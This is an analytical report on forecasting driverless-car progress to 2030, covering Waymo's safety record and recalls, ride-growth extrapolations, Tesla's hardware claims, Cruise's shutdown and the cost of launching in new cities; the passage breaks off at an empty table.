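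These results are strong evidence for a forecast of robotaxis in mapped cities but weak evidence for a forecast of Level 5, because they don't show how the cars would do elsewhere. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The cities in Waymo's comparison get little snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. It also covers only one company, because the others publish little or no mileage. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a car that beats it isn't necessarily as safe as a sober, attentive person.

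### Testing the growth exponent

Waymo's record also allows a rough check on Perrone's β, but injury crashes and serious-injury crashes give very different values. An earlier study by Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at 7.1 million miles. At 271.3 million miles, the reduction was 82%. Waymo's rate therefore fell only from 20% to 18% of the human rate while its mileage grew 38-fold, which implies a β of about 0.03. But its serious-injury crashes fell from 15% of the human rate to 5% between 56.7 million and 271.3 million miles, which implies a β of about 0.7. In Perrone's example, human-level safety would require a billion miles if β were 0.7 and would be permanently out of reach if it were 0.03.

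Neither is a good estimate, because Waymo changed its benchmark between the studies and kept adding new areas, and the serious-injury figure depends on three crashes. Better software may also be unable to lower the injury rate past a certain point, since other drivers cause many of the crashes. Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions, and in 13 of the 15 two-car rear-end crashes that IIHS studied, another vehicle hit the Waymo car. A model that counts every crash as a fault in the car's driving will therefore underestimate how quickly that driving improves.

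### Whether deaths can be judged yet

Waymo probably passed 275 million driverless miles in early July 2026, but this does not complete RAND's test, which requires a record without deaths. Waymo publishes deaths only together with serious injuries, and says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.

RAND's rate also doesn't quite fit a city robotaxi. IIHS counted 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles driven by humans, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is about twice RAND's figure, partly because a fatal crash between two cars is counted once for each car. At this rate, human drivers would have had about one fatal crash in the 50 million miles IIHS studied, and a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's clean record up to 2024 is therefore very weak evidence about deaths.

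At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, so no more than three can have been fatal, unless Waymo is still missing a police report. Its rate is significantly lower than the human rate if at most one of them was fatal, but the difference could still be chance if two or three were. A few hundred million more miles should be enough to tell whether Waymo's cars kill far fewer people than human drivers do, though detecting a 20% difference would take billions.

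To get an answer sooner, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but crashes that people caused are a poor test of whether the software would make mistakes that people don't.

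### Failures that averages hide

California counts any contact as a collision, however minor, so its count is much broader than Waymo's count of injuries. Hubbard reports 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from 291 in the second quarter even though the cars drove 18% farther. The rate was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published these figures. The rate per ride also fell, by about 29%, so extra empty driving does not explain the improvement. The 6.0 figure is not comparable with the human rate of 4.06 in the IIHS study, which includes only crashes reported to the police. In Waymo's national data, 41% of collisions with vehicles or objects changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph.

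Even a count of every contact can miss dangerous driving. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept it away. Nobody was hurt, so the trip would count as safe in an injury rate.

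In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, all of which had the defect. Human drivers make different mistakes, but thousands of robotaxis with the same software may all make the same one, and a single storm could trigger it in many cars on the same night. RAND's formula assumes that deaths happen independently, so it would understate this risk. Shared software also makes faults quicker to contain. On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted the whole fleet through weather controls and map changes while it worked on a permanent fix. This made the cars safer by limiting where they drove, but didn't improve their ability to handle floods.

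Waymo used the same remedy for another defect in 2026. It restricted freeway driving because its software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed, according to NHTSA. This problem would not have shown up in Waymo's published comparison with human drivers, which leaves out freeways.

The school-bus violations have lasted longer. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car passed a bus letting students off. By then Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the defect was that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

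Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars by mid-November and issued a formal recall in December, but the violations continued. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that by late January, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations and Atlanta's schools nine. Both districts asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were traveling to and from school. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

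Waymo says in its defense that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week, had hit nobody in these incidents and do better than human drivers. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the company's safety chief as saying that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 such violations a year. That may be right, but nobody can tell which is safer without knowing how often human drivers and Waymo's cars each commit a violation per stopped bus they meet. The slow repair is a concern in either case, because a forecast of rapid progress assumes that developers can fix a known fault and move on. A change to the driving software alone might not have prevented the January case in Austin, where a remote agent made the mistake.

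Eleven days later, a Waymo car hit a student near a Santa Monica school, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and estimates from its model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. That comparison starts when the child came into view, but a careful driver who saw other children and a crossing guard might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to drive near schools at such times.

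## The growth of driverless services and what it implies for 2030

Waymo's paid rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, from 50,000 a week to 500,000. If that pace continued, the company would give about 200 million rides a week by the end of 2030, several times as many as all US ride-hailing services give now. But growth has slowed since March, and a forecast for 2030 depends heavily on which period's growth rate it uses.

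### Rides, cars and cities

*Automated Ride Hailing* (Young, Duvall and Lott, 2025), prepared for a US national laboratory, lists Waymo's milestones up to April 2025. The later figures in the table also come from Waymo.

| Date | Waymo rides a week |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| October 2024 | 150,000 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
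| February 2026 | more than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 |

Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026) gives 15 million rides for 2025, or about 290,000 a week on average, which fits this series.

In *Q1 2026 earnings call*, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported that Waymo's rides had doubled in less than a year to more than 500,000 a week. Waymo has not announced a higher figure since March. *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), from July, mentions Waymo's new car but gives no ride count. In November the company still claimed only "more than half a million", according to El Comercio's *California prohíbe los robotaxis de Waymo en sus autopistas* (2026). The forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026) thinks the true figure is between 550,000 and 700,000, because Waymo has added cars, cities and miles since the spring.

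Waymo will therefore almost certainly miss its own target of 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026. When a co-chief executive announced the target in October 2025, Waymo was giving roughly 350,000 rides a week, by Young and colleagues' estimate. To reach the target, weekly rides needed to double about every ten months, a slower pace than their average over the previous year and a half. The target was too optimistic even though it allowed for some slowing and looked only 14 months ahead.

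The number of cities has grown faster than the number of rides. Waymo served five US cities at the start of 2026, 11 by April and, counting San José separately from San Francisco, 15 by September. But most of its cars are still in a few places. Bloomberg's breakdown of at least 3,800 cars, reproduced in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026), lists more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and only dozens each in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. In October Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). This expanded its territory by about a sixth, but a larger territory does not necessarily mean more rides.

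### Tesla, China and trucks

Tesla's service is much smaller than Waymo's. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that Tesla's cars had driven just over a million miles without a safety monitor by September 3, 2026, up from 380,000 in late July. That is roughly 100,000 miles a week, compared with nearly 4 million a week for Waymo in the second quarter. Tesla runs unmonitored cars in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, but does not publish how many. In Austin, it recently extended its closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) quotes Elon Musk explaining that the company was still working on not running over pets in the dark.

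Tesla says its unmonitored miles are growing by more than 10% a week. At 10%, its weekly mileage would double every seven weeks and pass Waymo's current mileage by the summer of 2027. This is possible, but a company with very few cars can grow by 10% a week by adding a handful, and keeping up that rate would later require adding hundreds each week.

The Chinese companies Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide also run robotaxis. McKinsey counts more than 250,000 commercial rides a week in China, about half of Waymo's total, but this single figure doesn't show how fast ridership is growing. BCG expects the large robotaxi fleets of 2035 to be mostly in China and the United States, and expects Europe to run only small pilots until at least 2030. A forecast of "large scale worldwide" in 2030 therefore depends mainly on China and the United States.

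The truck developer Aurora plans to put another 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on US highways by 2030, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026). To grow from about 200 trucks to 30,000 in four years, the fleet would have to double every 6.6 months, which matches the pace of Waymo's tenfold growth but for twice as long. The plan also exceeds the 25,000 driverless trucks that Goldman Sachs' *Autonomous vehicle market forecast to grow ridesharing presence* predicts for 2030. Trucks have a simpler job in some ways, since they can repeat a few highway routes, but they cannot avoid freeway construction, which has caused Waymo a lot of trouble.

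### Extending the curve to 2030

Tenfold growth in 22 months is 3.3 doublings, or one every 6.6 months. At that pace, the 57 months between the end of March 2026 and the end of 2030 are enough for 8.6 more doublings, which would multiply 500,000 rides by about 400.

Growth slowed during the 22 months the average covers. Rides grew fivefold in the first eleven and a half months, then only doubled in the next eleven. Growth was slower still in California, where state regulator data show that rides rose 50% in the year to September 2026, equivalent to doubling every 20.5 months. The table starts each pace from 500,000 rides in March 2026 and includes the number of rides it implies for mid-November, which allows a first check.

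| Pace | Doubling time | Rides a week, mid-November 2026 | Rides a week, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, May 2024 to March 2026 | 6.6 months | 1.1 million | 200 million |
| Waymo, April 2025 to March 2026 | 11 months | 810,000 | 18 million |
| California, September 2025 to September 2026 | 20.5 months | 650,000 | 3.4 million |

Only California's pace gives a 2030 forecast within FutureSearch's range of 550,000 to 700,000. The forecast based on the fastest pace was already off by a factor of about two after eight months. The fastest and slowest forecasts for 2030 differ nearly sixtyfold, although both are based on the same company's rides over overlapping periods.

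California's growth is a reasonable guide to Waymo's national growth because the state accounts for more than half of the company's rides. But California is also Waymo's most mature market apart from Phoenix, so the national total could grow faster as Waymo adds cars in new cities.

### What a 20% share would take

It may be more useful to work out how fast robotaxis would have to grow to carry 20% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2030. By one estimate, Waymo's 150,000 weekly rides in late 2024 were 0.27% of the US market, which implies a total of about 56 million rides a week. A fifth of that is about 11 million. To get there from 500,000 in March 2026, Waymo would have to double its weekly rides about every 13 months.

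The size of the market is the least certain input. Young and colleagues put it at about 20 million Uber and Lyft rides a day, or 140 million a week, two and a half times as many. California's records favor the smaller number. Donnelly (2025), in *Waymo surpasses 1 million monthly rides in California*, cites 300 to 320 million Uber and Lyft trips a year in the state, or about 6 million a week. If other Americans hail rides as often as Californians, the national total is about 52 million. For 140 million to be right, people elsewhere would have to hail rides almost three times as often, which is hard to believe of a country where many people live far from any large city. (If it were right, Waymo would have to double every ten months.)

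The calculation also assumes that the market stays the same size and that Waymo provides all the driverless rides. If cheap robotaxi rides doubled the market by 2030, reaching 20% would require one more doubling, and each doubling would have to take less than 11 months. But rides from Tesla and Amazon's Zoox would also count toward the 20%.

To reach the 20% milestone, Waymo's weekly rides would have to double every 13 months. If the company now gives about 600,000 rides a week, its weekly rides have quadrupled since October 2024, which is one doubling a year. The milestone therefore requires the average growth of the past two years to continue for four more, but growth was slower in the second year than in the first. If total rides grew at California's recent pace, Waymo would reach 11 million a week in late 2033, and in 2030 it would have about 6% of today's market.

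Counting cars gives a similar answer. Waymo's fleet grew from 3,871 in June 2026 to 4,488 in November, according to recall filings that FutureSearch cites. At 600,000 rides a week, each car gives about 19 rides a day. At that rate, a 20% share would need about 83,000 cars, more than 18 times as many as now. If the fleet kept growing at its June-to-November rate, about 43% a year, it would reach roughly 19,000 cars by the end of 2030 and carry a little under 5% of the market.

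Goldman Sachs predicts that the US will have 35,000 robotaxis in 2030, accounting for about 8% of ride-hailing. At 19 rides a day each, 35,000 cars would carry 8% of a market of 56 million rides a week, so the two figures are consistent and support the smaller estimate of the market's size. Reaching 35,000 cars would require somewhat faster growth than Waymo has had recently, but much slower growth than in 2024.

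Waymo also needs money to buy cars. It raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and borrowed $5 billion in October. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.43 billion a year earlier, on sales of $372 million. The $21 billion would cover about ten quarters of such losses, even if Waymo caused all of them. Waymo could expand a lot in that time, but if the losses grow with the fleet, investors will have to put in more money well before 2030.

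Young and colleagues put the number of US trips at 1.1 billion a day, so even a 20% share of ride-hailing would be only about one in 700 trips.

### California's freeway pauses

Annual growth in Waymo's California rides dropped from about 182% to 50% because it is now measured against a much larger base. Waymo gave about a million rides in the state in September 2025, nearly three times as many as a year before. Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California* shows the same boom in distance traveled. Passengers traveled less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024 and nearly five million by September 2025.

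Growth in 2026 was uneven. Hubbard reports that weekly rides peaked at 330,400 in April, then fell to 315,000 in June and an average of about 288,000 in July and August. They rose to a record 357,000 in September, only 8% above the April peak.

The summer dip coincided with a pause in freeway driving. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026) reported that Waymo stopped freeway rides in May in the four areas that then had them. Six of its cars had entered freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and seven more did so around San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo began restoring freeway rides at the end of July.

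The problem came back within months. On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. The company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that offered them, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026).

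The department noted that these incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action for those in May. It will not lift the ban until the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A recall later that month covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) lists 11 closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, three of them after the highway patrol case.

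Extrapolating a growth curve assumes that a company will keep the roads it already uses and add more, but Waymo's freeway service stopped twice in one year. The cars still give more than half a million rides a week without freeways. Most city trips do not need a freeway, but airport trips often do. In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman calls airports "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock".

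Regulation also held back growth for reasons unrelated to driving. Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) reported in July that a state agency's overdue decision was keeping Waymo out of parts of California and preventing it from charging for rides in its new car, the Ojai. Huneycutt (2026), a manager at the California Public Utilities Commission, issued the decision on August 14. Waymo's reported territory then grew from five counties to 18, though the company plans to introduce service there gradually. The 50% growth rate may therefore underestimate how fast Waymo could grow with all its permits, and overestimate its growth in a year without freeway service.

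### Empty miles and remote assistance

More miles do not necessarily mean more rides. Waymo drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 18% more than in the second, but gave 3% fewer rides. Passengers took longer trips, so the miles with a rider aboard rose by about 5%. Nearly all the rest of the increase in total miles came from empty cars, whose share rose to 47.9%. The average ride was 4.25 miles, and cars drove another 3.9 miles empty for each ride.

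This undoes much of an earlier improvement. The Driverless Digest's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* puts the empty share at 51.5% in January 2024 and 44.3% in September 2025, and it had fallen to 41.1% by the second quarter of 2026. Hubbard suggests the reversal may have happened because Waymo added cars faster than customers, sent cars to prepare new areas, or distributed them poorly while freeways were only partly open. If the first cause is the main one, more cars will not bring a proportional increase in rides. The other two causes could be temporary.

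Empty driving also weakens FutureSearch's case that rides have grown since the spring. The firm notes that Waymo's weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, to 6 million. But in California, rides fell even as miles rose 18%.

Cars needed help from remote staff 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about 4 times per 100 rides. Hubbard calculates a rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. The need for help therefore grew in proportion to miles driven, including miles without passengers, and the software did not become noticeably more independent over those six months.

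This rate would not prevent a much larger service. At 11 million rides a week, Waymo would have about 440,000 stops for help. If each took a remote agent two minutes, the work would fill only about 370 full-time jobs for a fleet of 83,000 cars. Goldman Sachs more cautiously estimates that one remote operator can manage three cars now, 10 in 2030 and 35 in 2040. The estimate of three cars looks pessimistic for Waymo, whose California cars each stopped for help less than once a day. But agents may do other work, and a company needs far more of them than its weekly average suggests when many cars need help at once. Waymo's cars, for example, shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

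### S-shaped adoption

New products often spread along an S-shaped curve. Sales grow slowly in absolute terms at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most of the people who want the product have it. In the simplest version, the logistic curve, the growth rate at any moment is:

growth rate = r(1 − N/K)

N is the current number of rides, K is the ceiling and r is the initial growth rate. When N is far below K, the bracket is almost 1, so the ceiling has almost no effect. If two services each give 50,000 rides a week, and one has a ceiling of 5 million and the other 50 million, the first grows at 99% of r and the second at 99.9%. Real ride counts aren't accurate enough to show this difference, even though the second service will eventually be ten times as large as the first.

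Rounding in Waymo's announcements and the choice of starting month are enough to change the ceiling of a logistic curve fitted to its milestones fifteenfold. A curve that exactly fits the figures for May 2024, April 2025 and March 2026 levels off at about 600,000 rides a week, which would mean that Waymo has nearly stopped growing. A curve that exactly fits the figures for October 2024, February 2025 and March 2026 levels off at about 9 million rides a week, or 16% of the US market.

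Slower growth does not necessarily mean that the ceiling is near. In the formula, growth slows because customers run out, but Waymo also had to wait for permits, cars and software repairs. Only 5% of American adults said they had ridden in a driverless car in a February 2026 survey, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Waymo's total also combines a separate growth curve for each city, and the newest curves have barely begun.

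San Francisco gives some idea of how large a share of rides robotaxis can win in one city. The investment firm BOND cites an estimate, based on email receipts, that Waymo went from zero to 27% of the city's ride-hailing in twenty months. If robotaxis did as well in every city, they would pass 20% nationally once they operated in cities that make up about three quarters of the market. But San Francisco is dense, has mild weather and has many people who like new technology. In California as a whole, Waymo's share was only about 6% in September 2026, assuming that Uber and Lyft were giving as many rides as before.

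Driverless services may never carry more than a small share of trips in places with good public transport. *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) describes a simulation of a city resembling Cologne, Germany, in which shared driverless cars carried 0.4% of trips. When the researchers banned ordinary private cars in the simulation, the share rose only to 4.8%, because most of the travel moved to public transport. The simulation used travel habits from 2017, before people there could try a robotaxi, so it may underestimate demand.

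Autonomy spreads more slowly among private cars because people keep them for so long. Victoria Transport Policy Institute's *Autonomous Vehicle Implementation Predictions* models this spread with an S-curve. As *Automated Taxi Booking Operations for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) summarizes the 2019 edition, half of new vehicles would be autonomous around 2040 and half of all vehicles around 2050. The 2040 date could be too late if the technology improves quickly, but the ten-year delay between the two dates is harder to shorten. *Automated and Connected Driving* cites a calculation for the United States that a new feature included in every new car from the start would still take 19.6 years to reach 90% of the cars on the road, which would be about 2046 if carmakers began today.

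## Cases in which the hardware was ready and the service was not

A growth curve for robotaxi rides starts with the first paying passenger, so it leaves out the years between a car that drives well in a demonstration and a service that anyone can use. Those years matter most for products still at the demonstration stage, such as a privately owned car that never needs a driver.

### Waymo from 2014 to 2020

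In about 2014 Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving software for five years, took a demonstration ride around Palo Alto in a car from the Google project that became Waymo. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the drive was perfect and that he had thought the product was very close. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public about six years later:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
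| About 2014 | Karpathy's faultless demonstration drive |
| October 2015 | A blind man rides alone on public streets in Austin |
| April 2017 | Invited members of the public ride in the Phoenix area, with a safety driver |
| November 2017 | Test cars drive near Phoenix with nobody at the wheel |
| December 2018 | A paid service starts there, still with safety drivers |
| October 2020 | Anyone in the Phoenix service area can hail a driverless car |

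Wladawsky-Berger, in *The Future of Self-Driving Cars and Robotaxis*, describes the 2015 trip as the first by a self-driving car on a public road, but Karpathy points out that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. The 2015 trip was new because nobody in the car could take over.

Karpathy attributes the delay to a "march of nines". A car that completes 90% of its drives without failing has one nine, a car that completes 99% has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. A perfect drive is weak evidence of how many nines a car has, because even a car that fails on 10% of its drives will usually give a perfect demonstration.

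A public service needs many more nines. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, or one in about 1.1 million rides the length of Waymo's California rides. Matching that rate takes six nines. Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, going from one nine to six would take about 8 to 12.5 years.

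Karpathy was guessing at the number of nines, and METR's figures for Tesla suggest slower progress, with a time horizon that doubles every 20 months and so takes five and a half years to grow tenfold. Waymo improved faster than either rate, perhaps because its cars were already past one nine in 2014 and it started in suburbs with wide streets and little rain. It also kept replacing its sensors and computers, which are now in their sixth generation, so better hardware may account for some of the six years.

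Much of the work goes into handling events so rare that a demonstration will almost never include one. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, has said that every week or month the fleet encounters situations a driver might encounter once in a lifetime. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 780,000 miles. Waymo's cars now cover about 6 million miles a week, so they should encounter a once-in-a-lifetime event seven or eight times a week.

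### Tesla's hardware promises

Tesla announced in October 2016 that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving "at a safety level substantially greater than that of a human driver". The announcement, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Throws The Gauntlet* (2016), lists eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors, a radar and a computer more than 40 times as powerful as the previous one. *Tesla Probably Won't Offer Autonomy Upgrades for Existing Vehicles* (Morris, 2016) reports that Tesla billed this as Level 5.

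The software was not ready even for ordinary driver assistance. For a while the new cars lacked automatic emergency braking, lane holding and active cruise control, all of which Teslas with the older hardware had. Tesla has since changed its computers several times:

| Computer | In new cars | Tesla's later position |
|---|---|---|
| The 2016 computer | from October 2016 | replaced it for owners who had paid for self-driving |
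| Hardware 3 | early 2019 to early 2023 | cannot drive without supervision |
| AI4 (Hardware 4) | since early 2023 | enough for "superhuman driving" |
| AI5 | planned for late 2025, then mid-2027 | will go to robots, while cars stay on AI4 |

Tesla's Hardware 3 computer was supposed to be sufficient for self-driving. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉为 HW3 车主开放 FSD 转移方案，购新车同步可享折扣* (2026) puts the number of owners with this computer at about four million. Musk first conceded in January 2025 that Tesla would have to upgrade it for people who had bought self-driving, according to Quartz (2026). He said outright in April 2026 that Hardware 3 could not drive unsupervised (Tesla, *Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). It has only an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, AI4. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory.

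At the shareholder meeting on December 3, Musk blamed a bug in a part of the chip that another company had designed. He said the difference should have been only threefold, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they’ve waited for* (2026).

Tesla is therefore a poor example of hardware that was ready before the service. For more than eight years the company said that its cars had the necessary hardware, and for most of the cars it was wrong. Nobody could have checked the claim in 2016, because the hardware needed for self-driving depended on software that did not exist yet. The forecast of a $1,000 computer as powerful as a brain has the same problem, because nobody has yet written the program that such a computer would have to run.

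Old hardware is also expensive to upgrade. A Hardware 3 car needs new cameras as well as a new computer, and Musk thinks Tesla would have to build small factories in large cities to do the work efficiently. In December he agreed instead to let owners transfer their self-driving purchase to a new car at a discount, but he didn't say how large the discount would be. If most of the four million cars never get the upgrade, their owners will have to replace them to get a driverless car.

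The AI5 chip shows how far hardware dates can slip too. In June 2024, Musk expected it in cars in the second half of 2025. He later moved the date to mid-2027 because Tesla needed several hundred thousand finished boards before it could switch its production lines (Electrek, 2025). Engineers completed the design in April 2026, and according to Electrek, a car chip usually takes another 12 to 18 months to reach volume production. Then, on November 22, Musk wrote that "Cars will remain at AI4" (quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla eyes AI5 chip as exclusive Optimus trait, not needed for self-driving*, 2026).

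AI4 may well be enough. This claim has better support than the one from 2016, because Tesla's robotaxis already use AI4 and had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver by early December, according to the German investor page *Tesla Aktie nach der Hauptversammlung*. But the robotaxis operate only in chosen areas, and customers' cars still require the driver to watch the road, even with version 15 of the software. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*, reports that Tesla plans to let customers' cars drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027 by adding them to its robotaxi fleet. That would be ten and a half years after the announcement and would still be Level 4.

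Tesla also has problems that never come up in a demonstration. Its software director, Ashok Elluswamy, mentions cars that get stuck and block junctions, or drop passengers in slightly the wrong place. The two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel, so its owner cannot drive it away if it stops somewhere awkward. MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026) reports that Tesla is holding back sales partly because owners need software to recover a stuck car.

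### The end of Cruise

Cruise had a working driverless service but later lost it. General Motors (GM) bought the company in 2016, and Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for these rides throughout the city at any hour.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her too. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have realized that she was under the car.

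Cruise staff met regulators the day after the crash to show them a video of it but did not point out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it thought Cruise had withheld information, and two days later Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had expected regulators to see the dragging in the video, but a poor internet connection had disrupted it. The firm blamed bad leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

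GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition, and moved what was left of Cruise into its driver-assistance work.

The crash did not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than human drivers. The cars had covered about 5 million driverless miles, and at the rate in Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about one crash with a serious injury over that distance. One such crash is therefore weak evidence about the cars' average safety. But the car made a kind of mistake that people rarely make, and regulators no longer trusted Cruise's account of the crash.

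Cost probably mattered as much as trust. *Here at Last*, an analysis for BCG (Hagenmaier, Pfaffinger et al., 2026), estimates that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 cars across 10 to 15 cities to break even on its operations. Cruise had only several hundred. GM faced years of further losses even if Cruise regained its permits, though a company with more patience or a stronger safety record might have continued. When the same department acted against Waymo in November 2026, it banned the cars only from freeways, and Waymo kept giving rides in the cities.

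### The cost of entering a new city

A company whose cars already work in one city still has to prepare for the next. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that starting a commercial service in a new US city takes up to two years and costs $15 million to $30 million. The work has three main parts:

| Step | Time in the United States |
|---|---|
| Approval to carry passengers without a safety driver | about two years |
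| Depots, charging, parking and staff | up to two years |
| Mapping, testing and launch | 6 to 18 months |

Done one after another, these steps could take more than five years, so the two-year estimate depends on doing much of the work at the same time. The launch date then depends on the slowest step. Software, connectivity and mapping account for most of the cost, but permits and depots take the longest, so a better way of mapping streets could make a launch much cheaper without making it earlier.

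Approval can take a long time because a single service may need several permits. Waymo needed permission from two California agencies for its San Francisco service. The Department of Motor Vehicles decided whether the cars could drive, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and regular use. The Public Utilities Commission decided whether they could carry passengers, with separate permits for rides with and without a safety driver and for free pilots and regular paid service.

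Waymo received its permit for driverless tests in October 2018 but could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. Permits caused only part of that delay, since Waymo did not begin driverless rides for its own employees there until 2022. The last permit application took about eight months, during which Waymo could carry passengers without a driver but could not charge them.

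Tesla's service also depends on state rules. At the end of 2025 it had about 130 cars in the San Francisco area and 30 in Austin, according to IBTimes UK's *From 1,500 Cars to Just 30*. California's rules kept a person behind the wheel, while the monitors in Austin sat in the passenger seat. A year later, Tesla has driverless service in eight cities, all in Texas and Florida. San Francisco had the larger fleet, so a shortage of cars does not explain why Tesla has no driverless service in California.

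The cost of launching in a new city is small for a company of Waymo's size. At $30 million a city, the $5 billion it borrowed in October would pay for more than 160 launches. Expanding the fleet in each city is harder. Hagenmaier and colleagues estimate that operators usually add 250 to 300 cars a year in each city, but judging by its recall filings, Waymo added cars at a rate of only about 100 a year per city between June and November 2026.

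In 2018 Waymo made deals for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and 20,000 Jaguars, but it still has only about 4,500 cars. It could have bought far more vehicles than it was ready to operate, so a shortage of base vehicles cannot explain all of its slow growth.

BCG expects about 350,000 robotaxis in the United States by 2035, which would require a much faster pace than its analysts observe today. An operator that added 300 cars a year in a city would have 3,000 there after ten years, so reaching the total would take more than 100 such cities. To meet the forecast, several companies would have to expand in each city at once, or each company would have to add cars far more quickly.

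### Whether each launch gets faster

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes can do serious harm. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people and organizations to adopt them. A better method can appear suddenly, but the later stages take longer because they depend on testing, regulation and changes in how people work. Developers also learn a lot from real use, but in dangerous settings they have to limit that use until they have evidence that the product is safe.

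Waymo's first six years and the end of Cruise fit this account well. The main counterargument is that a developer may have to go through the slow part only once. If the same software works in many places, each new city should need less work. Elluswamy says Tesla's supervised system in Europe has the same design and training procedure as the American one, with more European data, and expects the same approach to work for unsupervised driving.

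Waymo's launches allow a partial test. The table gives the time from the first rides for invited members of the public to a service open to everyone:

| City | First invited riders | Open to everyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
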